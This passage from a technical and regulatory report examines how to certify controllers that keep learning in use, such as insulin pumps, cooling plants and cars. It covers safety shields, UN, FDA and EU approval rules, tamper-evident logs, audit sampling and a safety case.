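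The team also lost the data of seven of the 79 participants because software had saved them incorrectly. In their monitoring paper, Trella and colleagues report that, as of spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no faults in the most serious category, which includes failures to save important data. This can be true despite the data loss because it covers only faults that the algorithm caused. A certifier should therefore ask about every fault, whichever component caused it.

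To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, assuming that messages had no effect in that situation. In some situations, the real algorithm's estimates moved well away from the simulated ones, so it had probably learned something. In another, where a participant who brushed poorly had not opened the app the day before, the estimates suggested that morning messages worked, but the simulations produced similar trends by chance. A manufacturer that presents a rising learning curve as evidence of improvement should have to pass the same test.

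### Cooling plants with operators and a backup controller

Cooling a large building is more like the control problems in driving and medicine than sending messages is, because the controller's commands act on machinery and their effects can be delayed. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that software from DeepMind and Google was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the software chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within limits the operators had set.

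The cloud software checked each action against those limits, and the local control system then checked it against its own. If the software broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the older rule-based controller at any time. Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They don't report how many violations, automatic switches or operator interventions occurred, so their account is much better evidence about the design than about how well the limits worked.

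*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the controller in Google's data centres as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The survey does count a later system, BCOOLER, whose developers describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller called BCOOLER on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems. BCOOLER retrained its model every day and explored on 5% of its five-minute steps, or about 14 times in a full day of control. It explored only among actions that had already passed its checks.

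BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on commands and 24 on results, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee the limits on commands by discarding any action that broke one, but for the limits on results it had to rely on predictions from ten neural networks. An action passed if the average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The researchers could accept this because the plants tolerated small violations.

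A Trane operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control. If BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the plant went back to its rule-based controller until an operator switched BCOOLER on again. This is cautious because BCOOLER could not resume control by itself after a failure.

Each test lasted three months, with control alternating daily between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. However, the researchers and Trane changed some limits during the tests. Some were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations left BCOOLER with no permitted action.

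Loosening a badly chosen limit is reasonable, but it changes what counts as a violation. If an operator raises the limit on water temperature from 45°F to 47°F, water at 46°F no longer violates it. An auditor therefore needs a dated history of the limits, as well as of the policies, to interpret a count of violations.

#### Sensor faults and a model that ignored actions

Luo and colleagues found some sensors stuck at one value and others reporting in different units from the limits they were supposed to check. No proof about the controller would reveal, for example, that a limit of 45 was set in Celsius while the sensor reported in Fahrenheit.

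BCOOLER also learned to compensate for sensors that had gone out of calibration. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the shared pipe, where the water was limited to 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, so the main sensor read 45°F, within the limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would have produced water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted. Maintenance can therefore make a learned policy unsafe, and a certifier should ask what the device does after someone repairs or replaces a part.

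The most worrying fault was that early versions of the prediction model often ignored the controller's settings and predicted the result from the state alone. The old controller had almost always chosen the same settings, so its records contained little information about what other settings would do, and a model could predict those records well without using the settings.

The researchers found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with relationships that cooling engineers already knew. These comparisons became the main test for deciding whether to release a new model. They also trained only on BCOOLER's own data because BCOOLER had tried more varied actions than the old controller, which had left about ten times as much data.

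The same problem could easily arise in an insulin pump. A model trained on patients who follow a fixed dosing rule might predict glucose accurately from the time of day and the size of the meal, without learning what an extra unit of insulin does. A shield built on that model would let dangerous doses through. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the model correctly predicts the effect of changing the dose, as well as matching past records.

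### A car that learned on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the driving company Wayve let a full-sized car learn to follow its lane by trial and error. The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg, and it drove on 250 metres of private road. Its inputs were one camera, its speed and its steering angle. The policy started with random parameters, and the software added random noise to the policy's commands to explore.

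A safety driver took over when the car left its lane and could not recover. Each episode ended when the driver took over or the speed exceeded 10 km/h, and the reward depended on how far the car had gone. While the driver returned the car to the middle of the road, the onboard computer updated the policy. After 11 training episodes and 15 minutes, the best version drove the whole 250 metres without an intervention. A version that learned directly from camera pixels, without first compressing the images, took 35 episodes and still needed one intervention.

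The result shows that learning on a real car can be fast, but it is very weak evidence of safety. The car was tested on the same route it was trained on, and driving 250 metres without an intervention lets us be 95% confident only that it would need fewer than about 12 interventions per kilometre.

Apart from the speed limit, safety depended on the driver, who had to act as the shield. Low speed made this practical. At 10 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within about 3.4 metres. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), the same driver needs about 53 metres, and an exploratory swerve could cause a crash long before the car stops. The experiment provides no evidence that exploring at ordinary road speeds is safe, even with an alert driver.

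The car did not learn about traffic either. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end the episode and restore the policy to its earlier state. This kept irrelevant interruptions out of the training data, but it also removed the encounters that a certifier would care about most.

Carmakers can avoid exploration in traffic by recording data from a fleet, retraining the driving system offline and releasing it as a new version. But if the cars all drive alike, their data will have the same weakness as the data from the old cooling controller. Human drivers vary more in their behaviour, so recordings of them may be a better source.

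### The effect of human supervision

In each of these systems, people could correct problems the software had missed, so a good safety record may be partly or mostly due to their corrections. Suppose a car's automatic limits fail once every 100 hours and a safety driver prevents 99% of the resulting crashes. In a test of 1,000 hours, the limits would fail about ten times, but there would be a 90% chance of no crash. If the company then removed the driver, it could expect about ten crashes in the next 1,000 hours.

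The certifier therefore needs a count of interventions as well as accidents. Kendall and colleagues report one because they measured success by interventions. Luo and colleagues explain when control returned to the old controller but do not report how often it did. Even a full count needs interpretation, since a nervous supervisor may step in when the limits would have worked. The manufacturer can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it, but that estimate depends on the simulator.

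Supervision in a trial can also be closer than in ordinary life. In the 13-week iLet trial, staff contacted participants within two days and again after a week, and saw them four more times. The results therefore apply to the pump together with that support. Someone who gets the same pump with less help may take longer to notice a failed infusion set.

The accounts of both cooling systems and the Wayve car come from the people who built them, who could choose what to publish. If companies published only their successful tests, the public record would contain no serious failures, however common they were. The Oralytics team had to register its trial publicly before starting it, as a condition of its US government funding. If developers of learning cars and pumps had to do the same for every test on a road or a patient, a certifier could at least see which tests had started and ask for any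 missing results.

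## What driving and medical device rules accept

Approval law determines whether a manufacturer may sell a controller that keeps changing. As of November 2026, UN documents on vehicles generally treat a retrained driving system as a new version that needs a new assessment. For medical devices, US and EU rules let a manufacturer describe some changes in advance and make them later without a new application.

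### The UN rules of June 2026

In much of the world, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must then build every vehicle to match that type. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) develops the technical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, agree on global technical regulations and then decide how to bring them into national law.

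In June 2026 the forum approved parallel rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the two treaties. Twelve members, including China, the EU, Japan and the US, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, and three others abstained (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in November. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will be adopted automatically unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an estimate of roughly a month for this, which does not fit the treaty's procedure.

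Under these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a product's life. It must also submit a safety case and monitor its cars after release. According to UN News, the car must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

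Road tests alone could hardly have shown that these systems are safe, because fatal accidents are too rare to measure in a practical amount of driving. But the approach leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents.

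Monitoring can catch a bad update only after it has reached the road, so warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt are useful. The European Commission presented a test of two such signs on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. Both measures are useful for comparing two versions of a system over many trips, but crashes are so rare that most individual alarms would be false. A learner that settled at the smallest gap its shield allows might set off the distance alarm constantly, and the manufacturer would at least learn that the car had no distance to spare.

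Requiring monitoring and a safety case does not settle whether a car may learn by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, lists the main parts of the draft global regulation: driving performance, interaction with users, company management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. None of these headings is specific to learning after release. The draft did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which CLEPA and OICA, the trade bodies for suppliers and carmakers, sought to clarify in *ADS* (2025). A separate UN working group has addressed learning more directly.

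### Retraining makes a new version

According to UNECE's account of the proposal for that working group, approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group is now writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. In the draft, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, continuous learning means incremental training during operation, and regulated automotive safety systems do not learn this way in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again and an assessor must re-assess before the manufacturer releases it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. That regulation requires manufacturers to manage their software updates and determine whether each one affects an approved function.

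According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document was still a draft in September 2026, and the group planned to submit a formal version to the forum in June 2027. Participants can still propose changes to individual paragraphs. As summarised, the statement describes how regulated systems work and does not expressly forbid anything. A reference document would guide authorities without binding them.

If authorities follow it, the car can be updated periodically but cannot learn continuously. How quickly the car improves would then depend on the assessor as well as the engineers. If each assessment took four weeks and the manufacturer could submit only one version at a time, it could release 13 versions a year instead of 52. The benefit is that a certifier always knows which policy the fleet is running.

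However, a car with frozen software can still explore. An approved version that picked a random gap between 22 and 30 m 1% of the time, and sent the results to the manufacturer, would fit the draft's description. The certifier therefore has to assess these random choices when approving the version.

#### How the position developed

The question of learning in individual cars had come up by February 2021. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) proposed treating AI as ordinary software, with no design requirements of its own. Russia's expert said nobody could verify the performance of AI systems. CLEPA's expert disagreed, citing black-box testing and statistical methods, but he named continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to the whole fleet, as an issue for regulators.

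Type approval depends on cars of the same type matching one another. If the manufacturer retrains one policy and sends it to every car, the cars still match, and an authority can approve the new version. If each car learns from its own trips, the cars no longer match, and the authority can't predict from a test of one how the others will behave.

By September 2022, the carmakers' body OICA supported the view that each new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. In May 2023, when the UN's working party on automated vehicles discussed CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the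 ITU's expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning features in automotive products. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it.

The working party did not adopt a ban at that meeting. In June 2024 the forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which recommends assessing AI systems before deployment and recommends that software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The document was originally called a resolution, but was renamed a guidance document because the subject was still immature.

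The word "significantly" leaves room for gradual change. Suppose each weekly update shortens the car's usual gap by half a metre. No single update looks significant, but after 36 weeks the gap has shrunk from 40 m to 22 m. An authority can prevent this by comparing each update with the version it last certified, not just the previous one.

If the authority tests each version on the same scenarios, the manufacturer can tune the car to pass them. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport body, therefore recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising test scenarios. It also argues that authorities should guarantee sufficient explainability, especially when developers use self-learning tools.

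#### Approving the company's process instead

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach to the UN group, in which an AI management system would cover how a company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the presentation, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for re-approval of each model update. The forum had not adopted the proposal by mid-November.

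The case for the proposal is strongest when updates are frequent, because a company that releases a new version every week cannot show through road driving that each one is safe before the next is due. An authority could instead check that the company's own tests are sound and that the company withdraws versions that fail them.

But a sound process can still release a dangerous version, since even a good statistical test may eventually pass an unsafe update if the company uses it every week. If the authority no longer approved each version, it would depend on the company to notice. A reasonable compromise would be to approve the process for updates that leave a fixed shield and its inputs unchanged, and to require a new assessment for any update that changes them.

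This compromise is easier with a modular car than with an end-to-end system, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. A manufacturer that retrains the whole model cannot point to a part that stayed the same. Japan raised related concerns in October 2026, including that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions and hard to reproduce their behaviour. It proposed that the UN's group on automated driving first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The group's proposed programme includes at least two rounds of amendments to the 2026 regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

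#### National rules

National law still applies in some countries despite the UN texts. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car asks its user to take over and the user does not respond, the system must bring the car to a safe stop, at the roadside if possible and otherwise in its lane. In cars that can request a takeover, the user can reactivate the system only after restarting the powertrain.

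A rule like this helps certifiers of cars that keep learning because it specifies what the backup controller must do, and updating the driving policy does not change that requirement. The manufacturer still has to show that each version hands over control to the backup in time.

The US regulator NHTSA says countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting a global regulation, and to tell the forum why if they cannot adopt it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that possible chapters include safety cases and "post-deployment enhancement", so the guidance may eventually address learning from use.

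### Changes the FDA can authorise in advance

Since December 2022 the US FDA has had explicit legal power to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it reissued in August 2025. Manufacturers are not bound by the guidance, but it shows what reviewers expect.

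A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short and each change specific enough to test. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A change that fails the evaluation must not go into use under the plan.

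The description should also say whether people or software will make each change. The FDA's guidance allows for both, so it does not exclude automatic learning. The manufacturer also has to explain whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. A change that differs between patients is harder to check because the protocol must work with the data from each device.

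#### Taking the pump through a plan

Suppose the pump gives 5 units of insulin at breakfast, and the manufacturer wants each pump to adjust this dose to its patient. The description could specify that the dose may range from 4 to 6 units in steps of 0.2, that the software may change it by at most one step a week, and that each pump adjusts its own dose automatically. The pump could then give only 11 different doses and would need at least five weeks to reach 6 units, which gives the manufacturer some time to notice a problem.

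The protocol could require each weekly dose change to pass the kind of statistical test described earlier, using the patient's own records. If a change failed, the pump would keep the old dose. The protocol must divide the permitted chance of error among devices as well as updates, because a 5% chance on each of 1,000 pumps could expose about 50 patients to a harmful change. It should also state which data the pump must ignore, such as readings taken while its tube was blocked.

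For the impact assessment, the manufacturer could start with the largest dose. A patient might usually end the morning at 120 mg/dL on 5 units. With 6 units, this patient's glucose would fall to about 80 mg/dL if each unit lowers it by 40, but to about 60, which is too low, if each unit lowers it by 60. In the second case, the manufacturer would have to narrow the range for sensitive patients or exclude them from the plan. It would also have to check 4 units, because too small a dose leaves glucose high.

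The algorithm in the simulated insulin trial by Thomas and colleagues would fit a plan of this kind fairly well, because a manufacturer could list all 27 candidate dosing ranges in its submission to the FDA. The manufacturer could not provide such a list for a learner that can propose any dose.

The table applies the same reasoning to several other changes to the pump. The middle column contains judgements about what the guidance would support, not FDA decisions.

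| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the glucose model each year, using the same inputs | Yes | It can fix the data sources and pass marks in advance |
| Each pump adjusts breakfast doses between 4 and 6 units | Yes | It can assess every permitted dose |
| The pump tries a random dose from that range one morning in ten | Only in part | Random dosing is how the device works from the start, so the original submission must justify it |
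| The pump raises its maximum rate from 3 to 4 units an hour after a good year | Doubtful | A pump limited to 3 units collects no evidence about 4 |
| The pump gives any dose that its model predicts will work better | No | The possible changes are not specific enough to test |

The third row shows the main limit of using these plans to control exploration. The FDA would have to consider the risks of random doses when it reviewed the original device, just as a vehicle authority would have to consider random gaps in an approved version.

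The FDA can also clear automatic adaptation in its original review of a device. It did this for the iLet pancreas, whose algorithms ordinarily adapt to the patient, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission each time a patient's doses change. The clearance is good evidence that the FDA will accept a policy that changes while a patient uses it, without an expert reviewing each new version. It is much weaker evidence that the FDA would accept exploratory dosing, which the FDA's summary doesn't mention.

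### The European exception for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before sale and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the article, adds that the changes must have been assessed at that time.

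As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment under EU medical device law. This would normally include software that controls an insulin pump. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply to medical devices by November 2026, so the exception had not yet been tried on a pump. For higher-risk devices, medical device law also requires an independent assessor to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. A manufacturer that satisfies Article 43(4) may therefore still need this approval for the same change.

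Cars fall outside this exception because the Act leaves vehicles to separate law. The Act's requirements do not apply to cars directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Type approval already had its own authorities and technical requirements before the Act, so a second approval system would have overlapped with it. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU's main vehicle law brings UN regulations into EU type approval, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets procedures for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

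According to UNECE, the proposal for the UN's AI group gave a similar reason for keeping vehicles separate, which was that general AI laws developed by different regions may not suit the automotive sector. As a result, a pump manufacturer in the EU will be able to argue that the pump's learning was determined in advance, while a carmaker has to rely on the vehicle rules and how they treat new versions.

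### Does a limit on behaviour determine a change?

Article 43(4) does not define "pre-determined". The term clearly covers a specific change that the manufacturer describes to the assessor in advance, such as raising the breakfast dose from 5 to 5.2 units in March. It is less clear whether the term also covers changes the pump learns when the manufacturer has specified only the limits within which it may learn. The two readings lead to very different devices.

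On the broad reading, a limit is enough to qualify for the exception, which is for systems that continue to learn. A manufacturer that already knew the final policy could install it before sale, so requiring that knowledge would leave the exception with almost no purpose. The Act's list of technical documentation also supports this reading because it includes a description of the technical solutions that keep a changing system in compliance. A shield is such a solution, and its proof holds for every policy the learner might adopt.

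The narrow reading requires the manufacturer to know the changed policy itself, or at least how it will perform. It is best supported by Article 43(4), which refers to changes in a system's performance as well as in the system. An assessor who had seen only the pump's maximum of 3 units an hour would have assessed very little of its performance, since a policy can stay within that maximum and still deliver no insulin, or far too much overnight.

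The narrow reading also makes it easier to notice when the evidence no longer applies. If the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin, the proof behind a shield may rest on a false model even though the pump stays within its limits. Reviewing the changed policy gives someone a reason to look at recent data. But a scheduled review of the model would also do this, even if the policy had not changed, and it would protect patients whose pumps never learn.

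A manufacturer might offer a third answer, that it has determined the update rule. If the rule has no random element and the pump records its data, an engineer can recompute exactly which policy the pump will adopt. This is valuable for investigating an accident, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe, because a completely specified rule can still be bad. The assessor still needs evidence about the policies the rule can produce.

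#### Counting the policies a limit allows

This gets harder as the limit allows more policies. If only the breakfast setting varies, there are 11 policies, and the manufacturer can test them all. The two readings then almost agree, because the assessor has seen every policy the pump could adopt, though the assessor doesn't know which one a particular patient will get. If the lunch and dinner settings vary in the same way, there are $11^3$, or 1,331, policies. With 20 such settings there are about $7\times10^{20}$, too many to test individually.

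The manufacturer may be able to check two dose combinations instead of 1,331, because more insulin lowers glucose. If all other dosing stays fixed, the largest permitted doses at all three meals give the worst case for low glucose, and the smallest give the worst case for high glucose. This shortcut fails if the pump also changes its background insulin in response to glucose, because a larger breakfast dose might cause it to give less insulin later. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, the manufacturer would need a shield with a proof that covers all the network's possible outputs.

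Even that proof covers only the limits the shield enforces. The car's safe-distance rule can keep it from hitting the car ahead under any policy, if the model is correct, but the rule does not show that the car obeys traffic lights or avoids blocking a junction. Both matter to an authority comparing the car with a competent driver. The pump's shield also cannot show that a new policy keeps glucose in range for 70% of the day.

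The broad reading is therefore more convincing when the evidence covers every policy the limits allow and every requirement the device must meet. A narrow range of meal doses could meet this standard, but a single cap on the pump rate would be too loose, so the manufacturer would have to add a test of each new policy's performance before the pump adopted it. The FDA's plans already pair a description of each change with a protocol for testing it, and European assessors could reasonably read "pre-determined" to require the same. A pump could then learn a policy nobody had seen in advance, but could use it only after the policy had passed tests the assessor had approved.

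## Records, audits and the safety case a certifier would need

An assessor who approves a pump's tests in advance is not there when the pump runs them, so the assessor depends on the pump's records to find out whether each new policy passed and whether the pump kept to its limits. An ordinary log of doses, or of braking commands in a car, leaves out much of the information needed to check this.

### What a log entry should contain

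Suppose the distance-keeping car is 21.8 m behind another car, both at 20 m/s, and its shield requires a gap of 22.0 m. A useful log entry might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and estimated state | Gap 21.8 m, both cars at 20 m/s | What the shield had to work with |
| Learner's proposal | Hold speed | How the policy would behave without the shield |
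| Probability of the proposal | 0.01 | How much the learner explores |
| Shield's decision | Reject and brake at 6 m/s² | Whether the shield applied its rule |
| Action executed | Braked at 4.3 m/s² | Whether the machine obeyed |
| Versions | Policy 41, shield 3, limits 2 | Which proofs and tests apply |
| Data behind the policy | Trips 1 to 9,200 | Whether faulty data entered the update |
| Assumption check | Braking of 6 m/s²: failed | Whether the proof still applied |

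In this entry the shield worked correctly, but the brakes were weaker than those in its model. Braking at 4.3 m/s², the car needs a gap of 36.5 m. A log that held only commands would show a correct emergency stop, so the executed action has to be measured, for example from wheel speed, rather than copied from the command.

The probabilities let an auditor check the amount of exploration. If a version is approved to explore on 1% of decisions, 100,000 decisions should include about 1,000 exploratory ones. A count of 1,050 could easily occur by chance, but 1,200 would be very unlikely.

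The UN already has requirements for a data storage system in automated cars. The system's main purpose, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), is to record data for monitoring overall safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. A recorder could do both without storing the actions that the car's software proposed but was not allowed to take. The UN group that takes over this work in December 2026 could add fields for these, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that its topics also include "software parameter adaptation".

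### Replay

In a replay, an auditor runs the recorded inputs through the same software version and compares the output with the log. If the policy picks actions at random, the log must also include the random numbers the policy used. A neural network's output can still differ in its last digits between runs, because some processors add numbers in a varying order, so the auditor and manufacturer have to agree in advance how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

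The shield is easier to replay than the policy because its distance rule is one short formula. An auditor can write a separate program for that rule and run every recorded state through both the program and the manufacturer's shield. Rerunning the shield alone would only repeat its mistakes, but if the two give different results, one of them has a fault.

For a continuously learning system, the auditor also needs the policy as it stood at each decision. A dosing network with 10,000 parameters takes about 40 kilobytes. If it makes a decision every five minutes, saving it after each one would take about 12 megabytes a day, which is manageable. A driving network with a billion parameters would take 4 gigabytes per copy, so the manufacturer would have to store the training data and random numbers instead and recompute the network when an auditor asked for it.

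### Tamper-evident logs

A manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a reason to edit its logs. A hash function makes editing detectable. It turns any record into a short code, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different code. If $r_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the device computes

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,r_i).$$

Each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it, so changing one entry changes every later code. The device sends its latest code to the regulator once a day. If the manufacturer later rewrites an entry, the recomputed code will not match the one the regulator holds.

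Hash chaining protects entries only after the device has recorded them. A false reading from a faulty sensor still enters the chain, and if the program skips an entry before hashing, nobody can detect the omission unless the entries are also numbered consecutively. The manufacturer could also alter anything recorded since the last daily code.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The pump makes 288 decisions a day. If each log entry takes 200 bytes, a year of entries takes 21 megabytes, so the pump can keep them all. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Its numerical entries take about 7 megabytes an hour, but saving one uncompressed image per decision from a single high-definition camera takes about 220 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces the storage needed, but it usually alters the images slightly, so a replay may give a different result.

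A car can keep all its numerical data and save images only around notable events. But the car's own software decides which events are notable, so there would be no images of hazards it failed to recognise. Also saving a random one in 10,000 images would give the auditor an unbiased sample of them and add only about 22 megabytes an hour.

Detailed logs are intrusive. Anyone reading a pump's log can tell when the patient eats and sleeps, and a car's cameras film people who never agreed to it. If a patient exercises a right to have their data deleted, the manufacturer may be unable to reproduce an update that used the data. It can keep the hash of the deleted entry to show that the entry existed and when, but it can't replay the update from the hash. An independent party could replay the update before the data are deleted and sign the result.

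When the limit depends on a fixed shield, a certifier can check the shield's proof without seeing the manufacturer's network, because the proof holds for any policy. The manufacturer must still disclose the shield, its model and every number in it. If the manufacturer learned the model from data, the certifier also needs those data, and can't check the guarantee if the manufacturer withholds them as trade secrets.

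### Auditing a sample of decisions

Suppose one decision in 10,000 bypasses the shield. The chance that a random sample of 30,000 decisions contains at least one bypass is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000}\approx 95\%.$$

If the auditor finds no bypasses, the bypass rate is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Whether that is low enough depends on how many decisions the system makes. One pump makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean ten or eleven bypasses a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day makes 360 million decisions a day, so the same rate would mean 36,000 bypasses a day.

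If a limit applies to every action, an audit needs to check every action. Software can easily do this by comparing each executed command with the shield's decision. Sampling is better for checks that take more effort, such as replaying a whole neural network or having an engineer look at the camera images.

The auditor has to sample individual decisions rather than whole trips, even if whole trips are easier to collect. Half an hour of driving contains 18,000 decisions, so two trips provide more than 30,000. But if all the bypasses happened on one trip in 100, perhaps because of a fault that appears only when the car starts in the cold, two trips would have only a 2% chance of including a bypass.

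The manufacturer should not know in advance which entries the auditor will sample. It can send the regulator the hashes for the whole period before the auditor draws entries at random. The auditor should also take extra samples where failures are more likely, such as the first hours after an update.

### Hazards the sensors missed

Suppose the car's radar and camera both fail to detect a stationary lorry, so the log shows an empty road. The learner proposes to hold its speed, the shield correctly allows it, and a replay gives the same result. The car hits the lorry, yet every entry in the log passes the audit.

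Disagreements between sensors give some idea of how often both miss a vehicle. If the camera misses 1% of the vehicles the radar detects, the radar misses 2% of those the camera detects, and their failures are independent, both will miss about 1 vehicle in 5,000. Rain that blinds both sensors would make the true figure higher, and no one could tell from the log by how much.

The auditor therefore needs records that do not come from the device, such as police reports, insurance claims and roadside camera footage for cars, or laboratory blood tests and hospital admissions for pumps. These records are sparse, but they don't depend on what the controller can detect.

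### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that a company tracks to see whether its product is still as safe as it claimed. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes, and leading indicators count warning signs, such as short gaps between vehicles. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study for regulators, argues that regulators need both kinds because a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough. AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends a set of metrics for companies deciding whether to deploy driverless taxi and delivery fleets.

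In the European Commission's October 2026 test, described earlier, distance to the car ahead and time to collision both separated crashes from normal driving well. The test used SHRP2, a data set of people driving their own cars, so the results may not hold for software that drives differently.

Even if they did, a good score would not show that a learning limit had held. The score measures how well an indicator identifies driving that ended in a crash, whereas the limit applies to every decision, including those that don't lead to one. A car that tried 15 m gaps at 20 m/s would break its limit each time, yet it might drive for months before the car ahead braked hard. It could also crash without breaking the limit if another driver cut in.

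Time to collision and distance can each miss a violation. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If two cars travel 5 m apart at exactly 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, but the shield's rule requires a gap of 22.0 m. Distance alone ignores speed. A 10 m gap is ample in a queue moving at 2 m/s but less than half the required distance at 20 m/s.

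A learning controller needs indicators built from its own limits. The simplest is the actual gap minus the required gap, measured at every decision. Another is the share of proposals the shield rejects, since a sharp rise after an update means the policy relies more on the shield. The manufacturer should report both for each policy version, because combined figures could mask poor results from one version.

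### A safety case for the distance-keeping controller

A safety case links claims about a product to the evidence for them. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) proposed a tree of claims for systems that change as they learn. Four claims support the main one, that the system is acceptably safe: its present configuration is safe, it can change configuration safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. They left the evidence for later work. The methods described so far can supply much of this evidence for the car.

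The car's top claim might be that, on motorways at up to 30 m/s, its choice of speed makes it hit the vehicle ahead less than once per million hours while it has permission to learn. Six sub-claims support this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | What withdraws permission to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield's rule prevents such collisions under any policy | A proof checked by software and by an outside expert | A situation the proof leaves out | A collision while every recorded assumption held |
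| The software applies the rule to every command | Code verification, replay with a separate program | A second route to the brakes or accelerator | Any command the shield did not approve |
| The model covers the real car and traffic | Brake tests, measured sensor errors, data on how hard other cars brake | Worn brakes, a lead car that brakes harder than assumed | A failed or overdue brake test, or a reading outside the model |
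| The backup controller works when needed | Track tests with wet roads and heavy loads | A fault that disables the shield and backup together | A failed activation or self-test |
| Updates change only the policy | Hashes of the shield, records of each release test | A new perception network that changes the shield's inputs | A wrong hash or a missing test |
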